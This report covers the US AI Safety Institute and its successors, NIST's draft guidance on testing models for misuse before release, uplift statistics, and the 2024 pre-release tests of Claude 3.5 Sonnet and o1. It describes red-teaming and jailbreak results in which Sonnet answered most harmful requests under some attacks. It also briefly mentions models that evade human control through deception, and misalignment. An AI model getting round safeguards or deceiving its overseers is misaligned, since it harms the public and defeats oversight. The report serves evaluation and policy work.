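# The US AI Safety Institute and NIST guidance on testing AI models for misuse before release

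## How the institute was set up and what it was allowed to do, 2023 to 2024

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was a small government office that tested advanced AI models and wrote voluntary guidance for the companies that build them. It took shape in 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, and still exists under another name. Its work bears on what a government should know about an AI model before the developer releases it.

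Among other things, officials would want to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network, and whether it would help much more than the tools that person already has. They would also want to know whether the developer's protections hold up against a determined user. These questions are hard to answer. When the institute published its first strategy in May 2024, NIST still counted "a lack of standardized metrics for frontier AI" (the most advanced models of the day) among the problems to solve.

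NIST was a natural place to work on that measurement problem. It has spent more than 120 years on measurement science and technical standards, and it had already published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It was less suited to enforcing the results. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* describes NIST as a "nonregulatory agency". It writes standards and leaves it to others to make them compulsory.

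### Executive Order 14110 and the models it covered

The institute's early agenda came largely from the AI order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). Biden called for ways to test AI systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use", and gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for doing so. Much of this work concerned what the order called dual-use foundation models.

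Such a model is trained on broad data, has a wide range of uses and contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The drafters gave three examples: a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; one that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and one that evades human control through deception.

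The weapons and cyberattack examples are cases of misuse risk, which NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes as the risk that models "will be deliberately misused to cause harm". It is misuse when a criminal uses a model to write software that locks up a hospital's records. If the same model gave a nurse the wrong dose, that would be an error, and catching it would require different tests.

The phrase about non-experts refers to uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, gave a harmless example in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), his interview with the institute's director. Allen had once spent months learning enough programming to make a computer game. A commercial language model later produced the same game immediately from a plain description. Allen worried that people who want to attack computers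 but lack the skill would get the same help.

Uplift is awkward to measure because the answer depends on what people without the model may use instead. Against a blank page, almost any model looks dangerous. Against a search engine and last year's models, a new one may add little. The order left this comparison open, and the office was still working on it three years later, when it asked for comments on a draft through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's official term for AI since September 2026.)

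Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer may train a model to refuse when a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, or add a filter that blocks the reply. Under the order, a model with dangerous abilities remained a dual-use foundation model even if its developer had added safeguards. This seems right for testing, because testers cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or a safeguard is covering it, and a cleverly worded prompt might later get past the safeguard. To understand a model, a government therefore needs to test its abilities and its safeguards separately.

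### Why published weights are a harder case

How a developer releases a model changes what a test has to show. Many companies keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it.

Suppose a developer learns a week after release that its model gives useful help with a nerve agent. If the model runs as a service, the developer can add a filter the same day, search its logs for people who asked, close their accounts or withdraw the model. None of this works if the weights are public, because the developer cannot recall copies on other people's machines or see what users ask them. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and run it without the developer's filters.

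Biden's order acknowledged part of this problem. The Federal Register text recognises "substantial benefits to innovation" from widely available model weights, along with security risks such as the removal of safeguards. The order placed no limit on publishing weights, but it asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations.

If a test wrongly suggests that a model is safe enough to release, the developer can correct the mistake for future use if it offers the model as a service, but can do little to correct it after publishing the weights. People can also modify published weights, so a test of the model as shipped covers only one of the forms in which they will use it. The phrase "easily modified" in the order's definition likewise implies that testers have to consider what the model could do after someone else has changed it.

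### The reporting threshold

The order also required companies to report to the government. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, this requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds were not part of the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which was based on a model's abilities and size.

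Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

The amount of computing power used to train a model is a rough measure of how dangerous it is. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, told CSIS in July 2024 that most models on the market had used up to about 10²⁵ operations, so the computing threshold mainly concerned the next generation. Kelly did not want the institute to look only at models above the threshold, and thought a model's abilities were a better guide than its size. Smaller models such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o were already improving on tests of scientific knowledge.

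Companies had to report their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of red-teaming, which means structured attempts to find a system's flaws. Once NIST had written its guidance on red-teaming, the reported results were to come from tests based on it. This requirement would have given the guidance some legal force, although NIST itself could not make anyone follow it. A bad result would not have barred a developer from releasing a model.

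The institute did not run this system. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, had the power to demand reports under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial capacity for national defence. The bureau first sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. It proposed a permanent rule on 9 September 2024, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024).

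### A small office without a statute

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, announced the institute on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England (Sandle and Shepardson, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, 2023). The Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models".

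The Commerce Department legally founded the institute under powers it already had, not under the order, according to the advocacy group ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*. People often credit the order because the institute was announced two days after it. Congress had passed no law to establish the institute, which made it quick to set up and easy to change. The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that a departmental decision could shift the institute's scope or abolish it.

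Raimondo named Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, as the first director in February 2024. Elham Tabassi became chief technology officer, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists five more appointments, made on 16 April. The best known of the five appointees was Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers.

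The institute found it easier to recruit talent than to secure money. The Center for AI Policy put its funding for fiscal year 2024 at $10 million. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), had about £50 million ($65 million) a year, according to Allen in the CSIS interview. In January 2025 the US office had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). It could also draw on a consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organisations, though the consortium could more easily comment on tests than run them on unreleased models.

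### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

The institute needed developers to provide access to their models before it could test them ahead of release. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that let the institute receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to evaluate the models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies in close collaboration with UK AISI.

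The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). In its announcement, NIST did not mention a minimum testing time, a pass mark or a promise by either company to wait for the results. The institute could tell a developer about a serious flaw, but it could not require a fix or block the release.

Kelly presented the institute's lack of regulatory power as an advantage because models were changing quickly, and an office that only gave advice could revise it quickly and work closely with the companies. Kelly also argued that developers had their own reason to cooperate, since a serious accident would damage the whole industry. Allen suggested, and Kelly agreed, that advice could also influence suppliers through their customers. For example, a bank's chief technology officer could read NIST's guidance and ask a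 supplier for proof that it had followed it.

This is plausible for a bank, which would bear some of the cost if a model it bought turned out to be unsafe. It is less convincing for misuse, because most victims of a cyberattack or a weapon are not the developer's customers. In those cases someone with authority has to act on the test result, and US law did not assign that job to anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that, as of June 2025, no federal statute had established broad powers to regulate the development or use of AI.

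The office's position was much the same in July 2026, when Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to listen to the office. By then the Commerce Department had used export controls to stop Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The office had apparently run its own tests days before the shutdown, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision.

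### What the revocation ended

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term (*House Document 119-28*, 2025). A further order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025).

The compulsory part was affected most. NIST was no longer under presidential instruction to write testing guidelines, and companies no longer faced a possible requirement to report results based on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had not finalised its reporting rule, and a general freeze on new regulations now halted it. ARI doubted that the rule would survive in its existing form, because some Republicans in Congress considered it a misuse of the Defense Production Act. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays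 a vital role in advancing AI* acknowledged that many people had criticised the use of this law to obtain test results, but suggested that Trump could have revised or removed the parts that relied on it and kept the rest.

The voluntary arrangements remained in place, and the institute could exist without the order. Guidance that NIST had already published remained available. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI depended on the companies' consent, and the office later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in 2026. More than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, had also asked Congress to give the institute a basis in law.

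In February 2025, after press reports that the Trump administration was targeting NIST, Meyer wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) that the institute seemed "effectively done for anyway". But the office survived. According to NIST, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

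## What the NIST drafts tell developers to measure before release, 2024 to 2026

US AISI published the first draft of its guidance for developers on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden's order. It was one of five products that the Commerce Department announced at that deadline, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), is usually called NIST AI 800-1. Its seven objectives run from anticipating misuse before a model exists to reporting on it after release. Each objective comes with suggested practices and a list of records that a developer could keep to show what it did. Developers may use other practices if they can explain why those work at least as well.

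The institute acknowledged that the science was weak. A model may answer questions about a pathogen correctly, but an attacker still has to obtain materials, grow the organism and spread it. Controls on those materials may prevent more harm than any change to the model. Cheap tests can also suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. Testers may have less time than a determined attacker, and some realistic tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run.

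### Anticipating misuse before training

Under the first objective, a developer lists threat profiles. Each profile describes someone who might misuse the model, the harmful task they would attempt, and the model abilities that would help them. The developer then estimates how much damage a successful attempt would do, how often people might try, and how much the model would help them compared with other models and digital tools they could use instead.

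The same ability may need more than one profile. If a model can find software flaws, a criminal gang might use it to extort money from hundreds of poorly defended clinics, while a foreign intelligence service might use it against one well-defended ministry. Developers could learn a lot about the first risk by testing the model on easy targets, but little about the second.

Developers should make these estimates before they build the model. They look for similar models whose dangerous abilities have already been measured, work out how the planned model will differ, and judge how far off the comparison could be. If the forecast is uncertain and leaves room for significant risk, they should consider measuring the model's abilities at intervals during development.

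An early forecast matters partly because the model could be stolen, a risk the third objective covers. Someone who steals the weights can use the model much as if the developer had published them. The institute therefore advised companies to "adjust or halt further development" until the risk of theft was within their limits. This is one of the few cases where an unfavorable estimate should stop a project before there is a finished model to test.

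Under the second objective, a developer sets a risk threshold for each threat profile, weighing possible benefits against the risk, and can revise it if the expected benefits grow. The institute gave no numerical threshold in this draft or the later one, so two companies with identical test results could make opposite decisions about release and both be following the guidance.

### Testing the model and its safeguards

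The institute suggested that developers could begin with cheap automated tests on tasks easier than the real misuse. If a model cannot find an obvious flaw in ten lines of code, for example, it is unlikely to be able to hack a bank, and the developer can stop there. If it succeeds, or the result is unclear, the developer should move to slower, more precise tests.

Easy tests save money only when models fail them. In its later draft, from January 2025, the institute acknowledged that leading models often matched human experts on the simpler chemical and biological tasks, which limited the risks those tasks could rule out. Models have improved a great deal since then.

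Developers should also try to get the best possible performance out of the model, because an attacker would. Under the July 2024 draft, they should assess what someone could do with the model's weights and other software tools. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, developers must treat the result as less certain. They should check whether the test questions were in the model's training data, since training on the answers will make a model look more capable than it is.

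A separate practice covers safeguards. Before concluding that an attacker is unlikely to succeed, a developer should verify that a well-resourced red team has tried and failed. The team should be outside experts with no incentive to go easy on the model, and should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If the attacker would still have more time or skill, the developer can compensate by giving the team extra access or splitting a hard task into parts.

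The red team also has to find the lowest level of access at which it can succeed, from limited use over the internet up to possession of the weights. This is probably the most useful result for deciding whether to release the weights openly. If the team fails over the internet but succeeds with the weights, the developer has a good reason to sell access to the model and keep the weights private.

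### What the first draft says about releasing weights

Under the fifth objective, a developer should widen access to a model "only when misuse risks are adequately managed", which means at minimum that the risks are within the developer's own risk tolerance. The institute's examples of widening access are offering the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use it) and releasing its weights.

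The first draft does not ban publishing weights or set a level of ability above which a developer should keep them private. Open release has to meet the same condition as any other release. But the institute warns that sharing weights can "significantly limit options to monitor for misuse" and to respond to it, and that a developer can do little to undo the release. In the appendix on safeguards, it advises developers to "consider when it is appropriate" to share weights, but gives no criteria for deciding.

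If the risk is too high, the developer should modify, delay or cancel the deployment. The institute also suggested leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the most risk the developer will accept, with a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks. It noted that people keep finding new ways to extend a model and get around its safeguards after release. By that reasoning, a developer publishing weights needs an especially wide margin, though the institute did not say so.

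The last two objectives mostly apply after release. They cover monitoring for misuse, legal protection for outside researchers who test a model in good faith, payments for finding flaws, and public reports. For models with public weights, the institute could only suggest that developers look for other signs of misuse and use what they learn to guide their next release.

### What changed in January 2025

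The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) came out on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. It still has seven objectives but grew from about 20 pages, not counting notes, to nearly 60. Most of the new material is in three appendices on measurement, chemical and biological risk, and cyber risk.

The measurement appendix separates tests that show what a model can do in the real world from tests that only rank it against other models or people. Capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text, are mainly useful for ranking. They are smaller and tidier than real systems, so a high score does not directly show that a model can attack a real network. But a new model that scores lower than models already available probably will not be much better than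 they are at finding real flaws.

Such comparisons need a reference model, which is an already released model given the same tests (NIST calls it a "proxy model"). They cost little, and the institute recommended them especially to organisations with few resources. In the institute's biological example, laboratory studies have found that model A helps people synthesise viruses. The developer of model B might then judge B's risk manageable if B scores much lower than A on questions about laboratory problems. This reasoning makes sense if A is already public, because B then adds little risk, but if A is not public, B could still be dangerous despite its lower score.

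The cyber appendix has the only worked calculation in either draft. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm grows in proportion to the number of attacks, the added risk is a quarter of the existing harm from that kind of attack. The institute warned that real effects were unlikely to be so simple, because new targets may be harder to attack than the old ones, or easier attacks may attract more attackers. Still, a defender could dispute these assumptions more easily than a label such as "moderate risk".

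There have been few biological attacks, so there is less data to calculate with. The appendix therefore focuses on the barriers an attacker faces, such as a lack of laboratory skills, equipment or motivation, and on which of these a model could help overcome. It also recommends safe substitutes for dangerous experiments. For example, testers could check whether a model helps people make a harmless virus using techniques similar to those for a dangerous one.

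The institute gave developers of open models more practical advice. They could offer a model through an API first and publish the weights after seeing how people used it, and they could work with the websites that host models to deal with versions made for misuse. The institute also added "if necessary" to the objective on protecting a model from unauthorised access, which makes sense for developers who intend to release the weights. A new section described what others could do, including cloud companies, hosting sites, app stores, outside auditors and government agencies, which have classified information about attackers that companies cannot gather themselves.

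The second draft gives developers much better instructions for measuring risk than the first, but it is less firm about how the results should affect the decision to release. It dropped the practice of identifying an unacceptable level of risk and setting a threshold for each threat profile. Developers should instead match expected abilities to safeguards and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". For deployments that remain too risky, the advice now mentions modifying or delaying them, but not cancelling them. The institute also removed its advice to share information with independent people who could publicly disclose a developer's failings. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* does not list any of these among the main changes.

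### Marginal risk and how hard it is to measure

The second draft also applies explicitly to marginal risk, which the institute defined as "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". The July version already had developers compare a model with an attacker's other tools. The measured marginal risk can change considerably depending on what the model is compared with.

In an invented example, researchers give a harmful task, or a safe substitute for it, to three groups of 50 people. In the group with only web search, 5 people succeed (10%). In the group that can also use models already released, 7 succeed (14%). In the group with the new model, 8 succeed (16%). The new model's uplift over web search is 6 percentage points, but its marginal risk is 2 points, because released models account for the other 4.

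That 2-point difference is one person in a group of 50. With groups that small, its 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the results are compatible with the new model lowering people's success rate by 12 points or raising it by 16. Even the 6-point uplift over search could easily be chance. The researchers would need roughly 2,400 people in each group to reduce the margin on the smaller difference to 2 points.

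The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended samples large enough "to rule out concerning effect sizes", but did not say how large an effect is concerning. An effect of 2 points might be far too much for a pandemic pathogen, but might add little to what criminals can already do in a common kind of online fraud. Without a threshold, a developer cannot work out how many participants a study needs, and a study that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one.

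The institute also advised that participants in uplift studies should have the skills of the attackers they stand in for, and should get time to learn how to use the model. Researchers should prevent the groups from sharing information and, in laboratory studies, allow several attempts, because people often improve a lot after a first failure. They should also look closely at the best performers, because an average can hide the two or three people for whom the model made the difference, and a few people may be enough to make a biological weapon.

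*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized laboratory trial of 153 novices. Help from the AI models of mid-2025 did not significantly change how many of them completed a core set of biology tasks. This is fairly good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. The trial cannot exclude a smaller effect, because on a task that half the participants complete, a trial of this size with two equal groups has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. It also cannot settle the question for models released well over a year later.

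Developers cannot easily run a full laboratory trial before every release. The institute suggested running one perhaps once a year, identifying which of the model's abilities helped people, and writing automated tests of those abilities for new models released between trials. This seems sensible, as long as the next model helps people in roughly the same way as the last one.

Measuring only marginal risk can also miss a growing total, however many participants a study has. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, and published weights stay in it permanently. If five models in a row each add 2 points, every developer can report a small marginal risk while the total rises by 10. The institute did not provide a method for adding up these increases. A developer that also reported uplift over web search would at least show the total.

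### The comments on the first draft

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the July draft, according to NIST. *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), from SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 companies in the information business, asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed for carrying them out. It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. The institute partly addressed both points. It did not label individual practices, but it added a note that some objectives may be out of reach given the state of the science, and it accepted that a developer's size and resources could affect what the developer does.

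The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the first draft but asked for a way to report misuse after release. That draft already included sending reports to incident databases, and the second draft extended internal reporting channels to the public. The Center also asked for the guidance to cover systems of several AI agents, where misuse can spread from one agent to the next. The second draft discusses agents that automate cyberattacks but not this problem. It also does not adopt the Center's distinction between predictable risks and those that depend on context.

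Supporters of open models seem to have influenced the guidance. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and the new advice on staged release and marginal risk is consistent with that. Assessing marginal risk especially helps developers of open models, because they can point to similar models that anyone can already download.

Groups focused on AI safety and governance wanted broader coverage. In its response to the draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended arranging the objectives by the stages of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The AI Safety Institute kept its original order but added a diagram placing the objectives along those stages. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI noted a need for future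 guidance on accidents, in which a model causes harm nobody intended, and misalignment, in which it pursues goals its developers did not want. The second draft still excludes accidents, so a developer could follow all of it without testing for them.

### The narrower guidance that followed

Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. NIST's notice, last updated that February, gives no date for a final version, and it is unclear whether the office still intends to produce one. Its later guidance has covered one kind of test at a time.

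The first of these documents, NIST AI 800-2, appeared in draft on 30 January 2026, after the office was renamed CAISI. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers tests that a computer can run and score without a person judging each answer. The draft is mainly for the technical staff who run these tests at AI developers, companies that use AI and outside testing organisations. Its practices cover, in order, deciding what to measure and choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

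This kind of guidance can make scores from different laboratories easier to compare and reproduce. It is less helpful for judging what a score means for the risk of misuse. NIST acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot meet every goal of an evaluation, and asked for comments on when they are more or less useful than other methods.

The draft on uplift followed on 24 November 2026, after the office had become CAISSI. NIST numbered the draft SP 2400-801 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

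## Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, and the agreements that followed, 2024 to 2026

Before US AISI published its second draft, it and UK AISI jointly tested two models ahead of their release under US AISI's August 2024 agreements. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and the second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* four weeks after that model's release and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* thirteen days after o1's.

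Both models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The testing methods still matter because the office has not since published anything as detailed about an unreleased American model.

### Access and set-up

The institutes had "a limited period of access" to each model and did not say how many days. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on practice tasks, looked for faults that might be lowering the model's performance, fixed them, and then ran the full set. They had to run the full set twice with o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that the early version OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its output. It also lacked some of the protections planned for the public version.

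In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model replied with its next action, such as a command to run. The software ran the command on an isolated computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model solved the task or reached the step limit.

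US AISI and UK AISI compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June 2024 version and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test used all three. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison. In the Sonnet tests, they tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet. They considered this the cautious choice because it made them less likely to miss a dangerous improvement in the new model, but a small lead for Sonnet could also come from the tuning.

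### Biology

Only US AISI published biology results. It tested each model on 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical laboratory research, and measured the share answered correctly. The questions covered DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and figures and tables from research papers. US AISI charted the scores with error bars but did not give most of them as numbers.

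Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on questions about cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences, where it could use software tools. With one attempt per question, o1 did worse than the experts on everything except tables. It matched the experts on cloning when US AISI asked it each question 20 times and took the most common answer, but there were only 33 cloning questions.

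US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 and the reference models had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Their scores generally fell, partly because the marking was strict. For example, o1 lost credit for answering 380 when the correct length was 379.

None of these tests measured knowledge of biological weapons. US AISI said that without laboratory uplift studies, it was still uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk.

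### Cyber

Both institutes used capture-the-flag puzzles. US AISI took 40 from Cybench, a public collection drawn from professional-level competitions, and gave each model ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 100 messages per attempt. Sonnet solved 32.5% of the puzzles at least once in ten attempts, and the best reference model solved 35%. Sonnet's average success rate per attempt was 26.5%, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. The June Sonnet averaged 25.3% and o1-preview 25.8%, with standard errors of 6.4 and 6.5 points, so the differences among the three models were well within that margin.

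o1 scored higher, at 45% ± 8.0 against 35% ± 7.6 for the best reference models. o1 solved every puzzle that any of the others solved and three more, all in cryptography. Its lead over the upgraded Sonnet was four puzzles. After accounting for both models having attempted the same 40 puzzles, the true gap on puzzles of this kind could be from about zero to 20 points.

UK AISI used 47 puzzles and wrote or commissioned 32 of them privately, which made it less likely that the models had seen the answers in training. It counted a puzzle as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. On 29 puzzles suited to a technical person with no security background, Sonnet scored 90%, the June version of Sonnet 82% and GPT-4o 52%. On 14 puzzles for an apprentice with one to three years' experience, the scores were 36%, 29% and zero. The difference between 36% and 29% is one puzzle, and the standard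 error on Sonnet's score is about 13 points.

In the second exercise, o1 scored 79% at the easier level and the upgraded Sonnet again scored 90%. On the apprentice puzzles, o1 scored 36% and Sonnet 46%. (The technical report's summary also gives o1 46%, but its results section and the institutes' web page both give 36%.) UK AISI was by then counting 13 apprentice puzzles instead of 14. Sonnet's own apprentice score rose by 10 points between the exercises, as much as its lead over o1 in the second, so a gap of this size is very weak evidence of which model is more dangerous.

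UK AISI's hands-on work with Sonnet is more informative. Staff gave the model hints, or corrected it partway through, to find out how much help it needed. On one apprentice-level puzzle, they supplied the right strategy and part of the code, but Sonnet still could not write a working attack. This makes it less likely that Sonnet failed because of a clumsy set-up.

### Software and AI development

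To learn how far a model could help build other AI systems, including harmful ones, US AISI gave the models nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent improves a machine-learning program. The unimproved program scores 0% and the best human result scores 100%. Sonnet averaged 57.3% ± 7.3 over five attempts per task, compared with 46.2% ± 5.3 for its June version and 22.5% ± 6.3 for GPT-4o. US AISI did not find Sonnet's lead over the June version statistically significant. In the second exercise, which allowed ten attempts under somewhat different limits, o1 averaged 47.7% ± 4.0 and Sonnet 48.6% ± 6.1.

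UK AISI used its own mix of tasks and reported average success per attempt. Sonnet scored 66% in software engineering, against 64% for the best reference model, and 47% in general reasoning, against 35%. o1 scored 50% in software engineering, against 67% for Sonnet, and 57% in general reasoning, against 58% for o1-preview. Across all tasks that take an expert less than an hour, o1 averaged 55% ± 7, Sonnet 58% ± 8 and o1-preview 60% ± 8. All the models failed nearly all of the longer machine-learning tasks.

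On a set of tasks where some of the tools may be faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and o1-preview in 73%. The newer model, o1, seems unlikely to have been that much worse. A more plausible explanation is that the early version tested had trouble with tools, in which case the score understates what the finished model could do.

### Why the scoring rule matters

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The model would therefore score 10% under a rule that measures the success rate per attempt, and about 65% under a rule that counts any success in ten attempts.

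This visibly affected o1's score. The model solved one of its three extra cryptography puzzles in only one of ten attempts, which added 2.5 points to its score under the any-of-ten rule and 0.25 points to its average. The results below are from the o1 exercise, in percent with standard errors.

| Model | Cybench, average attempt | Cybench, any of ten | MLAgentBench, average attempt | MLAgentBench, best of ten |
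|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5 ± 7.1 | 45.0 ± 8.0 | 47.7 ± 4.0 | 81.0 ± 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 29.8 ± 6.9 | 35.0 ± 7.6 | 48.6 ± 6.1 | 72.5 ± 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 25.8 ± 6.5 | 35.0 ± 7.6 | 48.7 ± 6.9 | 78.3 ± 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 26.2 ± 6.5 | 32.5 ± 7.6 | 30.0 ± 7.0 | 62.1 ± 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.0 ± 5.8 | 27.5 ± 7.1 | 23.6 ± 5.3 | 55.9 ± 9.8 |

On MLAgentBench, o1 came third by average attempt and first by best attempt, although the margins of error overlap. The average also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. A model that averages 10% may have a one-in-ten chance of solving each task, or it may always solve a tenth of the tasks and never the rest. With ten attempts at each task, the first model would solve about 65% of them at least once, while the second would still solve 10%.

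The right rule depends on how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back. Someone cracking a stolen password file can keep trying and will know at once when an attempt works, so even ten attempts may be too few. Someone breaking into a monitored network might set off an alarm on the first try. A person following bad laboratory advice may not discover the mistake for weeks. The institutes reserved the any-of-N rule for tasks where a user can easily check whether the agent has succeeded.

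The length of each attempt also affects the results. Halving the limit to 50 messages would have lowered Sonnet's Cybench score by less than one point, but o1 kept solving new puzzles after the other models had levelled off. In 2026 UK AISI reported that raising the limit on computing power changes both the abilities it measures and how fast the best models appear to improve.

### Safeguards

The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks and UK AISI tried both public and private ones. AI graders judged whether the model had complied, and UK AISI staff checked samples of the grading by hand. In both sets of tests, Sonnet answered most of the harmful requests under at least some of the attacks. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

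This was the clearest finding in either exercise, and it did not depend on small differences between models. Both institutes noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses. They tested only the protections built into the model, not the monitoring and account bans a company can add when it runs its own service.

### Whether the results could support a release

In both reports, the institutes warned against treating the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and said real users would probably find ways to get more out of the models. They also said their comparisons were not reliable enough to rank the models.

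If a new model scores close to an older model already in public use, that can be evidence that releasing the new one adds little risk. But the tests have to cover the tasks an attacker needs, and the testers have to get equally good performance out of both models. The older model's risk must also be acceptable. The 2024 exercises did not show that any of these conditions were met. For instance, they left out social engineering, and UK AISI had few puzzles above apprentice level and none at the level of a national intelligence service.

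The outright failures are better evidence, because a model that cannot finish an apprentice-level puzzle even with an expert's help is unlikely to run a sophisticated attack alone. These failures gave some reason to think that Sonnet was not a major cyber threat in October 2024, regardless of how it ranked against other models.

Neither test is known to have changed a release decision. The institutes shared initial findings with each company before launch, and Anthropic released Sonnet despite the safeguard findings. Neither the institutes nor the companies are known to have reported a delay, condition or fix that resulted from the tests, though the findings could have had some effect in private.

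### More agreements and fewer published results

On 5 May 2026, after renegotiating its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and allow for work in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure a model's abilities separately from its safeguards.

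CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but few are public. By November 2026, NIST had published results from at least eight model evaluations. Two were from 2024, and the rest were all of Chinese models. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed account of what a model can attack might help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking a test's error margins and scoring rules, which made a large difference in 2024.

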